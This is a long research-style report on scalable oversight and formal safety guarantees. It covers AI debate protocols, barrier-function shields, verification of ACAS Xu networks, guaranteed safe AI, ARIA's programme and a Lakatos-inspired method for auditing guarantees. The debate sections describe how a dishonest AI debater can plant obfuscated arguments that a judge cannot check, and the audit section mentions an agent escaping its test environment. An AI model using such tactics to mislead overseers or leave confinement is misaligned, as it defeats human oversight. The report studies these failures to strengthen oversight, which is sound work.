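In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer while a human judge decides who won. They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who reads one written argument can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. If two opposing debaters take turns, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with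 limited memory, however long it takes. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof resembles the analysis of a board game. "White can force a win" means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another good move, and so on to the end. With ten options at each of 20 moves, there are $10^{20}$ possible games, but the judge has to see only the final position of one. If the claim is true, its defender can always choose a move that keeps it true, and if it is false, the opponent can always choose a reply that keeps it false.

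The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. Nobody expected real systems to have unlimited computing power, but according to Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020), researchers hoped that the systems' efficient ways of representing problems would be enough. Anyone who applied the theorem to real systems was therefore assuming, without saying so, that an honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument with feasible effort.

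### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found the counterexample by running debates between people. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but picking the false one each time the dishonest debater divides the range again would amount to factoring the number.

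They concede that this example would probably not defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. The problem was harder to fix in their debates about physics, which included questions about icebergs and a train on a circular track. A dishonest debater would pick a relevant claim that had about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong, argue for it, and repeat. Eventually the argument contained enough false claims to support the wrong answer, and neither debater knew which claims were false.

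The judge cannot reject every long argument in which critics find no specific error, because a dishonest critic can claim that a correct argument contains a mistake somewhere. Checking steps at random will probably miss a single error in a very long argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, the judge can trust only conclusions that the debaters themselves have the resources to verify. In complexity terms, the guarantee then covers only MA instead of PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a judge who can toss coins needs just one short written proof.

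### Repairing the theorem

The first repair removes the need to search for a hidden flaw. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved that an honest debater can win with a feasible number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The debaters must write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, so an opponent can check each one. An argument with six levels and ten subclaims at each branch would take a million steps to write out.

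*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to arguments that nobody writes out in full. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person can judge the answer directly. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true, and the prover has little to gain by challenging any of them.

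This protocol needs the argument to be stable. Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $M$ the rule that combines them into a conclusion. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every random list of answers $z'$,

$$\Pr[z'_i \ne z_i] \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Pr[M(z') \ne M(z)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An argument that needs all of its 99 subclaims to be true has $\rho = 99$, because a single error in an unknown place overturns it. If the conclusion follows from a majority of the 99 and 66 are true, overturning it takes errors in at least 17 of those 66, and $\rho$ is about 4. If 50 are true, one error is enough and $\rho$ is 50.

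Stability protects an honest prover. If the estimator's probability for the main claim is wrong by some amount, its probability for at least one subclaim must be wrong by at least $1/\rho$ of that amount. The honest prover follows the largest error down to the final question, where human judgement exposes it. The rewards grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round to make up for the shrinking error.

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, according to a July 2026 revision. An early definition limited the error in each answer given the answers before it, while the revised one limits the overall error in each answer. The two differ when errors occur together, and only the revised definition covers that case. Suppose nine subclaims are all true and the estimator reports a 1% chance that all nine are false. Each answer then has an overall error of 1%,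 but if the first answer is false, the second is certain to be false too, which is an error of 100%.

A dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the estimator can still match it on average with only moderately more computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. However, the computation they allow the estimator grows at least as fast as $4^q$ for $q$ subclaims, which is more practical for ten subclaims than for 99. An honest prover may also be unable to win with a correct but unstable argument, such as a mathematical proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims.

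Debaters can make an argument stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a vote, but safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol does not check. If nine studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong about 0.09% of the time. That figure rises to 10% if all nine rely on the same data, so that they are all right or all wrong together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed this problem as open, and the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* develops it.

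### Making stability checkable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) builds the stability check into the rules. The first debater now gives an answer to every subclaim. The second solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, to find $\rho$ for those answers. If $\rho$ is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues there.

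The linear program also gives the probabilities for this choice. It assigns each subclaim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$ and minimizes the sum of the weights, while requiring every set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion to have a total weight of at least 1. The minimum sum is $\rho$. If the main answer is wrong, the wrong subclaims form such a set, so choosing in proportion to the weights picks a wrong subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$. Over $d$ levels, a debate therefore exposes a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, about 4,700 debates are enough to catch a false answer 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each branch, checking every final question would take 9.5 billion judgements.

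The second debater does not need to know where the flaw is. The guarantee also holds for every question, not just on average, as in the 2025 version, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

Stability is a case of lemma-incorporation because the condition comes from the step that failed. That step failed because an honest debater could not find the one false subclaim. In a stable argument, the conclusion can be false only if enough subclaims are false for a random choice to find one. Requiring the whole argument to be written out also deals with the failed step, but it excludes many safe arguments, just as Legendre's restriction of Euler's formula to convex solids excluded many solids that satisfy the formula. The 2025 condition was hard to check because it refers to the correct answers, which nobody knows during a debate. The 2026 protocol applies the condition to the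 answers the debater has claimed.

Li and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of questions needed in their model. Suppose each step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ and all the final questions are different. Then any method that learns about human judgement only by asking questions, and errs with probability at most $\varepsilon < 1/2$, needs at least $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\rho^d$ questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which replaces the two debaters with a single prover, uses a related condition. One of its results requires the computation to tolerate errors in a small share of the human answers, and Li and colleagues show that this limits $\rho$.

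The theorem still assumes that the combining rule is right and that people answer the final questions correctly. If the judges share a mistake found in most published papers on a topic, even a stable debate will confirm that mistake. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" among its open assumptions. A guarantee of honesty is also limited, since *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that an honest debater can still reveal harmful information in the transcript.

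### Experiments with debate

The theorems describe the best strategies, which training may not find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) therefore argues that learning should be central to the theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with one, three and eight billion parameters in prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its prover's average reward was mostly negative, and the larger models did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted from the original claim and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability of about one half.

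Guan and Hou say that this does not refute the theory, but they call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment cannot establish that the failure is structural, because the models were too weak to break a claim into relevant parts, the debates were shallow, and no test included a deliberately hidden flaw. The results do show that good incentives are not enough when the debaters lack the skill to respond to them.

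Tests of judges are more encouraging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three sets of experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which recorded judges' initial beliefs, found that only the human judges corrected their views. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped weak judges with the narrower task of labelling a stronger model's answers for use in training. It also cites experiments with four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best when the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system was fixed, but all four methods succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

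## Proofs about systems acting in the world

Debate and off switches rely on a person to catch a bad answer or action. A car or an aircraft can crash before anyone reacts, so engineers try to prove in advance that its controller is safe. Such a proof requires a world model, a mathematical description of how the vehicle and its surroundings respond to each action. It also requires a specification of what must never happen, and a verifier to check the controller against both.

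### A car that must stop before a wall

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards a wall. In the world model, the car has speed $v$ and is a distance $d$ from the wall, and full braking slows it at a constant rate $b$. The specification is that $d$ never falls below zero.

A car one metre from the wall at 20 metres per second still meets the specification, but no controller can save it. Engineers therefore look for a barrier function, which is zero or more only in states where a safe way out remains. Stopping from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/2b$, so a suitable function here is

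$$h(d, v) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

A supervising program, or shield, lets the network drive while $h$ is positive and brakes fully when $h$ reaches zero. During full braking, the distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed at rate $b$, so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v - \frac{v}{b}(-b) = 0.$$

Therefore, if $h$ starts above zero, neither $h$ nor $d$ ever becomes negative. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, including its size.

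Suppose the model's braking rate is 8 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the shield starts braking 25 metres from the wall and the car stops exactly at it. If the real brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres first and hits the wall at about 46 km/h. If they respond at once but a slippery road reduces the braking rate to 3 metres per second squared, the car hits the wall at about 57 km/h. Neither crash refutes the theorem, which applies only to a car whose brakes respond instantly and slow it at the modelled rate.

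Lemma-incorporation would write both conditions into the theorem. If the delay is at most $\delta$, the car does not speed up during it, and the braking rate is at least $b_{\min}$, then the function

$$h(d, v) = d - \delta v - \frac{v^2}{2b_{\min}}$$

gives a valid proof. With a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 3, the shield brakes 77 metres from the wall. Engineers can test both limits on a track. The price is that the car also brakes three times as early on dry roads, where it has no need to.

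### Aircraft that must not collide

ACAS Xu is a system under development that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a very large table. Aircraft computers have little memory, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. Those networks became a standard test for verifiers.

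Most of the early work verified the networks alone. One typical property is that if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network orders a turn. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties "only sanity checks". The network gives a new order every second, so even if it is proven to order a turn, the aircraft may not turn far enough, or the next order may turn it back.

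Julian and Kochenderfer analysed the networks and aircraft together for two simplified systems, one that orders climbs and descents and one that orders turns. In the first, the networks reduced a table of 1.22 gigabytes to 103 kilobytes and gave the same order as the table 94.9% of the time. To find out whether the other 5.1% mattered, they calculated every order the networks could give in each region of the sky and every way the aircraft could respond, then followed the results forward in time. They proved both systems safe for aircraft whose accelerations and turn rates stay within set limits, then loosened the limits until the proof failed. The method can also allow for slow pilots and inaccurate sensors. The networks for climbs and descents handle only intruders in level flight, and those for turns assume one fixed speed for each aircraft.

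Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 networks of the prototype itself. They worked backwards from collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. They calculated which states one second earlier could have led to each collision, and kept those in which the networks would have given the required command. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is inactive. To keep the number of cases manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. If they could not prove the rounded system safe, they refined the grid until they found a collision in the original system.

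They found such collisions even though their assumptions favoured the system. The other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed, the sensors were perfect, and the aircraft obeyed every order instantly. A safety proof under these assumptions would not have covered an intruder that turns, but a collision under them is a real fault, because the system must be able to avoid an intruder that flies straight. Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed. That proof does not cover the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs.

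*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a similar fault in networks that order aircraft to climb or descend. Earlier research had proved a range of manoeuvres safe, so the paper's method searches for orders outside that range. In one case, a network issues an order to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more just after the system has issued one to climb at that rate.

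### How often papers state their assumptions

The survey by Li and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers write down conditions like the car's braking delay. They chose 43 papers on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which checks a system while it operates. They searched for phrases such as "assume", "subject to" and "provided that", and recorded each guarantee with the conditions that supported it. They left out conditions too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. They recorded 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in total. They labelled each assumption with one or more subjects, and labelled a sample twice to check consistency.

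| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | The form of the equations, how closely they match the real system |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other vehicles, people, faults, the accuracy of a simulator |
| Physical | 18.7% | Starting position, limits of the brakes, timing |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Measurement noise, missed obstacles |

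The label for choice of mathematical representation alone accounted for 35.5% of the total. Assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how fast their outputs can change, were rare even for types of guarantee where networks are common in practice. Most papers treated a network like any other mathematical function.

The survey cannot measure what share of assumptions the papers left unstated, because it counts only stated ones. Li and colleagues infer the gaps from low counts where they expected high ones. They acknowledge that page limits may explain some omissions and that working engineers may be more careful than the literature suggests. They advise authors to state limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee changes as those limits loosen. Julian and Kochenderfer had done much the same for their aircraft's movements.

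### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a world model, a specification and a verifier for advanced AI in general. It calls a system guaranteed safe if these components give it a quantitative safety guarantee. This may be a proof, a limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes correct with enough computation. The specification should express the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and where it cannot be exact, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

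"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. At level 1, the model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 3, human experts have fully audited a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, a proof connects the model to the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with a stricter model for its sensors than for its dealings with people.

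Since nobody can predict exactly what a person will do, the world model can list possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. If a pedestrian might stop, walk on or run, the verifier must show that the car is safe in all three cases. The specification can be harder to write than the world model. "Avoid collisions" is manageable, but "never give harmful advice" requires a definition of harm and a model of what people will do with the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to simpler measures used in place of harm.

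Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most $\varepsilon$, a proof that covers $n$ steps supports a confidence of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ in the real world. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, that is 99% for ten steps but only 37% for a thousand. The bound on $\varepsilon$ must also hold in the states that the AI system chooses to enter. An estimate from ordinary operation may not cover those states, just as a reward model's data may not cover an optimised policy's answers.

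### Whether a world model solves anything

Critics and proponents agree that a proof is about a model and not about the world, but they disagree about how much work that leaves. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that asking for a world model only moves the safety problem elsewhere, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to study the threats directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

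In the wall example, the braking rate of 8 may be wrong, but because it is written down, an engineer knows what to measure. This favours the proponents as long as people can read the model and test its assumptions, but Hatfield-Dodds has the better argument if the model is too large to read or nobody can test its assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the system's knowledge could be spread through its weights in a form that nobody can audit. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or interpretability, so they suggest listing possible behaviours instead.

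Another dispute concerns AI systems that take no actions and only supply designs or solutions, with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds argues that anyone can turn such a system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. A proof about each answer would not cover the resulting loop, just as the early proofs about ACAS Xu did not cover the flight.

### Whether anyone can build one

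The other objections are about feasibility. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters far too large to verify. That is too strong as a general claim, since LipNeXt has two billion parameters and still yields certificates. But its developers designed it for this purpose, and the certificates cover only small changes to an image. Proponents mostly accept that large language models are too large to verify. They want to check each proposed action before it takes effect, much as the shield overrides the car's network without analysing it.

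Safety is harder to prove in biology. An earlier proposal suggested DNA synthesis machines that would work only with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds said that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Other critics pointed out that in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation would also need accurate starting data, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

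People and hardware cause further difficulties. A chatbot's developer cannot know whether a user will ignore an answer, post it online or put it in a political speech. Someone who buys a machine with a safety proof cannot easily tell whether its circuits match those in the proof.

Proponents replied in 2025 that a model can be true without being exact. It may predict, for example, only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For a virus, they suggested checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect people, and nobody would have to simulate a body. The check would also block some useful gene therapies. This approach is a promising way to avoid an impossible calculation, but it replaces "harmless" with "unable to enter human cells", which does not rule out a toxin or a crop disease. Another proponent said the DNA proposal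 had never required a machine to judge sequences. A biosafety board would list the permitted ones, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing else.

They also proposed monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup controller if observations stop matching the model. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup could still recover after the main controller's next few steps. Shorter proofs are easier to find, but a hundred successive proofs of ten steps each still depend on the model for a thousand steps. The monitor helps only if it detects an error while the backup can still recover. A car can detect a slippery road in time if it brakes gently on the way, but not if it first brakes 25 metres from the wall.

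Proponents recommended formal safety guarantees for electricity grids, supply chains and other well-understood systems, and said they were a poor fit for chatbots or for anything that depends on what one individual does. Critics complain that proponents call the work urgent because of powerful general AI, but rely on closed domains to argue that it is feasible. Proponents answer that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a hostile AI system could do, even if nobody can prove anything about the system itself. This is a reasonable defence of a narrower goal than making advanced AI safe in general.

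AI has since made proofs much easier to find. This removes much of the doubt about the verifier, but not about whether a model of a cell or a crowd is accurate.

### From power grids to software

The largest practical test so far is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another system's actions and keep it within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, AI with a quantitative safety guarantee was to outperform existing methods in at least one real operation, such as balancing an electricity grid.

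ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part of the plan in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills without special funding. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round will run to completion. Ammann adds in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

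ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now focuses on tools for writing proofs and on cybersecurity. According to its web page, eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to software that contains AI agents.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that modelling physical systems has failed. But the promised demonstration on a physical system has not happened, and the programme has moved to an area where its critics already expected proofs to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software. seL4, the verified core of an operating system, has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a piloted helicopter. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on Ammann's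 list of later applications, and the programme ends in 2027. According to the thesis, it is also an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them.

Researchers have also begun to verify the rules that AI agents follow. Bensalem and colleagues describe VeriGuard, which proves a policy correct in advance and then monitors the agent, and Agent-C, which uses a logical solver to enforce rules about the order of actions. Attacks on VeriGuard almost never succeeded, and Agent-C enforced its rules in every case on retail and airline tests. But both tools check an agent's plans only against its instructions and policies, not against the state of the world. An agent required to verify a customer's identity before paying a refund could follow that rule perfectly while accepting a forged document.

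Bensalem and colleagues propose separately checking whether the plan follows the instructions, whether the system is approved for its surroundings, and whether each movement stays within physical limits. If each check fails at most 1% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 3%, even if the failures are related. Shields could enforce the physical limits, but they require a model of how the environment responds to actions, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that nobody has such a model for the environments where language-model agents work.

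Even a proof about software that confines an agent requires a world model, because the proof has to describe every connection to the outside, including connections like the package registry in the Hugging Face attack.

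## How to audit a guarantee for excluded cases

A proof that a software agent cannot leave its test environment may overlook a connection to the outside, and someone has to find that connection before the agent does. Lakatos gave four rules for the equivalent problem in mathematics. The first is to try to prove and refute a conjecture at the same time, and to list the lemmas the proof relies on. The second is, when an example refutes the conjecture, to find the lemma it breaks and make that lemma a condition of the theorem. The third is to check whether an example that breaks a lemma also refutes the conjecture. If it doesn't, the fourth is to look for another lemma that serves the same purpose in the proof and survives the example.

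Currie puts the result in logical notation. A conjecture has the form $\forall x\,(P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x))$, such as "every polyhedron satisfies Euler's formula". What the proof establishes is $\forall x\,(P'(x) \Rightarrow Q(x))$, where $P'$ collects all the premises the proof uses. In a safety guarantee, $Q$ is the promised property, $P$ is the condition under which users expect it, and $P'$ is the condition under which the proof delivers it. The excluded cases are those for which

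$$P(x) \ \text{ and not } \ P'(x).$$

### Six steps

Lakatos wrote about mathematics, and this section applies his rules to learned systems. The resulting method is this report's own synthesis, not an established auditing standard, although safety engineers already use several parts of it.

1. Write down the claim as users understand it. The product page is a better source for this than the paper, and the users themselves are better still.
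2. Write down the theorem with all its quantifiers, in order. If it contains a probability, write down what varies at random, which may be the training data, the inputs or the verifier's own samples.
3. List every lemma in the proof and every modelling step between the theorem and the real system. Go through the domain, the probability measure, the object, the property and the checker. Mark each assumption as stated, dropped from the public claim, or unwritten.
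4. Try to build a counterexample to each assumption, then see whether it makes the users' claim false as well. If the assumption can fail without doing any harm, the proof needs a weaker assumption and the claim can stay as it is.
5. Ask whether selection can reach the excluded cases. Consider an attacker, a training run, an optimiser and plain heavy use.
6. Withdraw the claim, or add the missing condition to both the theorem and the claim, and say who will check it and how.

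### Telling a sound restriction from monster-barring

A developer can always cheat at the last step by adding a condition just to exclude an embarrassing case. Three questions help to detect this.

An auditor can check whether a condition was derived from the proof step that failed. The 17-edge rule for polyhedra was not, and neither is an arbitrary margin subtracted from a certified radius to allow for rounding. Such conditions exclude the known counterexample but may well miss others found later.

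One step in the audit is to determine whether anyone can check the guarantee's condition on a real system. The 2025 version of the stability condition for debate could not be checked this way because it depended on unknown correct answers, but the 2026 version can be.

When a counterexample has narrowed a theorem, an auditor can check whether the public claim became narrower too by comparing the product page from before and after the counterexample. Martin and Pease (2013), in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines*, explain that monster-barring keeps the wording of a conjecture but changes the meaning of its terms. If the theorem now covers less and the page still reads the same, one of the words on the page has changed its meaning.

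A restriction that did not come from the proof can still be reasonable for a while. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue sees nothing wrong with restricting the claim to convex polyhedra first and analysing the proof afterwards. Similarly, a company might keep its vehicles off snowy roads, and say so publicly, until its engineers know why the vehicles fail there. This is honest exception-barring, whereas keeping the original claim and redefining "road" to exclude snow-covered roads would be monster-barring.

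### Exposing assumptions and attacking them

Writing a proof in a language such as Lean makes its hypotheses explicit, because the checker rejects any step with a missing premise. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this for 89 algorithms that make language models run more efficiently. An AI model wrote each algorithm as a graph of assumptions, definitions and theorems, linking each theorem to the statements it relies on, and Lean checked the proofs. A separate test required every line of the program's logic to correspond to a statement in the proof.

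Twenty-six of the algorithms were for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. A method is exact if its output has the same distribution as the large model's. Sadalski and colleagues obtained proofs of exactness for eight published methods, including five whose developers had claimed exactness without proving it.

The graphs also show which results no longer hold when an assumption fails. In the original form of speculative decoding, the small model always drafts the same number of tokens. One later method varies that number, and its graph shows that only the theorem about cost depended on keeping it fixed. An auditor could use a graph of a safety proof in the same way. But the project's aim was to discover better algorithms, and Lean cannot check whether an assumption is true of a real machine. Formalising the proof about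 the car and the wall would show that it assumes a minimum braking rate, but not whether the car can brake that hard on a wet road.

The next step is to test the assumptions by searching for counterexamples, which AI has become good at finding. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial functions that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. According to the conjecture, if such a function stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example is extremely quick to verify, and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. An auditor can likewise check a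 counterexample without trusting the program that produced it.

Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, describe an earlier method for testing conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and edges. A program chooses which edges to include and receives a higher reward the further the graph violates the conjecture. In an audit of a guarantee, the reward could be the gap between the score in the proof and the score on the deployed chip. The search can find a fault only if it varies the conditions that cause it. For example, an attack that changes only the pixels will never find a fault that depends on how many images the chip processes together. A search that finds no faults does not prove that there are none.

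### Monitoring assumptions while the system runs

Some assumptions are true one day and false the next, so they can't be verified in advance. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, proposed checking them continuously. Engineers first prove that the system is safe if certain assumptions hold. They then build a monitor for each assumption that uses sensor data to estimate the probability that it holds, and combine these probabilities into a single estimate.

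If the assumptions guarantee safety, the system is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. So if the combined reading $m$ overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most $e$,

$$\Pr(\text{safe} \mid \text{reading } m) \ge m - e.$$

The proven limits on $e$ cover only two assumptions and are loose. Suppose both monitors are perfectly calibrated, so that an assumption holds 80% of the time when its monitor reads 80%. The simplest way to combine the two readings is to multiply them. If the product is $x$, neither reading can be below $x$, and under the paper's independence conditions both assumptions hold with probability at least $x^2$. A combined reading of 50% therefore guarantees only a 25% probability that both assumptions hold.

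Independence matters even more for backups, because a single cause such as fog can disable both of a vehicle's sensors at once.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles. One was a car with a weak engine that had to reach a hilltop within 110 steps. Its proof assumed the gentler of two possible slopes. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins sometimes got stuck. The assumptions were worth monitoring because when they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle only 6%.

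The product of the two readings predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Given one safe and one unsafe moment, the product would be higher for the safe one 78% of the time for the car and 82% for the underwater vehicle, compared with 70% and 80% for the better single monitor. But in the range of readings where it was least accurate, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles. Making the monitors more cautious fixed this for the underwater vehicle but made little difference for the car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

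### Recording doubts

Engineers often argue that a system is safe using a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence supports a series of claims. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out rules for handling doubts, which they call defeaters, about such an argument. While a defeater remains open, every claim that depends on the doubtful part counts as unsupported, including the claim that the system is safe. If an investigation confirms the defeater, the developers must change the argument or the system, perhaps by adding a monitor. If it refutes the defeater, the doubt and the answer stay on file for the next reviewer.

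Developers may also accept a confirmed defeater as a residual risk if they judge it insignificant. Auditors should look closely at these decisions, because a case that is insignificant in ordinary use may be easy for an attacker to find.

Bloomfield and colleagues leave the search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, to other work. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends building a countercase, a complete argument that the system is not safe. This resembles Lakatos's advice to prove and refute at the same time. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses published safety cases to classify defeaters. Auditors can use the taxonomy as a checklist, although the paper leaves user trials to future work.

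*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, which is a doubt about a safety claim. In one example, the claim is that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the doubt is that there may be unexpected turbulence higher up. A card for this doubt would record its assumptions, where it applies, what should cause someone to reopen it, and what risk remains after the fix. An audit of a formal guarantee needs much the same record so that others can later reconstruct the reasoning behind each doubt.

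### Auditing an invented certificate

Suppose a company sells a delivery vehicle and advertises its stop-sign recognition as "certified against tampering". Like LipNeXt, the network limits how fast its scores can change, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most 4 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. A lead of more than 2 therefore protects a label against any change to the image of size up to 0.5. The company took 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and the network labeled 900 of them correctly with a lead of more than 2.

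Users understand the claim to mean that the vehicle will recognise any stop sign it meets, even if someone has interfered with it. If $x_1, \dots, x_{900}$ are the certified photographs and $f$ is the network, the theorem is

$$\forall i \le 900,\ \forall x:\quad \|x - x_i\|_2 \le 0.5 \ \Rightarrow\ f(x) = \text{stop sign}.$$

The users' claim is about signs on the road, while the theorem is about 900 photographs and pictures that are almost identical to them. At least seven assumptions lie between the two:

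| Assumption | Grade | Known counterexample | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each new picture is within 0.5 of a certified photograph | Dropped | Almost any new picture | Measure the lead on the vehicle, for every picture |
| Tampering changes a picture by at most 0.5 | Dropped | A sticker | Road tests, or a separate certificate for patches |
| No change of size 0.5 can add or remove a sign | Unwritten | A distant sign in fog | Measure contrast, and use a map of signs in fog |
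| The vehicle's arithmetic matches the proof | Unwritten | Networks that misbehave in one number format | Add a proven allowance for rounding |
| The verifier is sound | Unwritten | Verifiers that certified planted errors | Planted errors, and a second verifier |
| The camera is working normally | Unwritten | Mud on the lens | A monitor |
| A vehicle that recognises the sign will stop in time | Unwritten | A wet road | A proof or track test for the whole vehicle |

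The first assumption fails as soon as the vehicle moves. Even a change in brightness too small to see can move a picture much further than 0.5, so the certificates cover almost nothing the camera will see. The vehicle can fix this by measuring the lead for each new picture, which takes little extra computation with this kind of network.

The fog example takes some arithmetic. Suppose that a distant sign covers five by five pixels and that fog leaves each of its 75 colour values only 14 steps away from the background. Erasing the sign then moves the picture a distance of

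$$\sqrt{75} \times \frac{14}{255} \approx 0.48,$$

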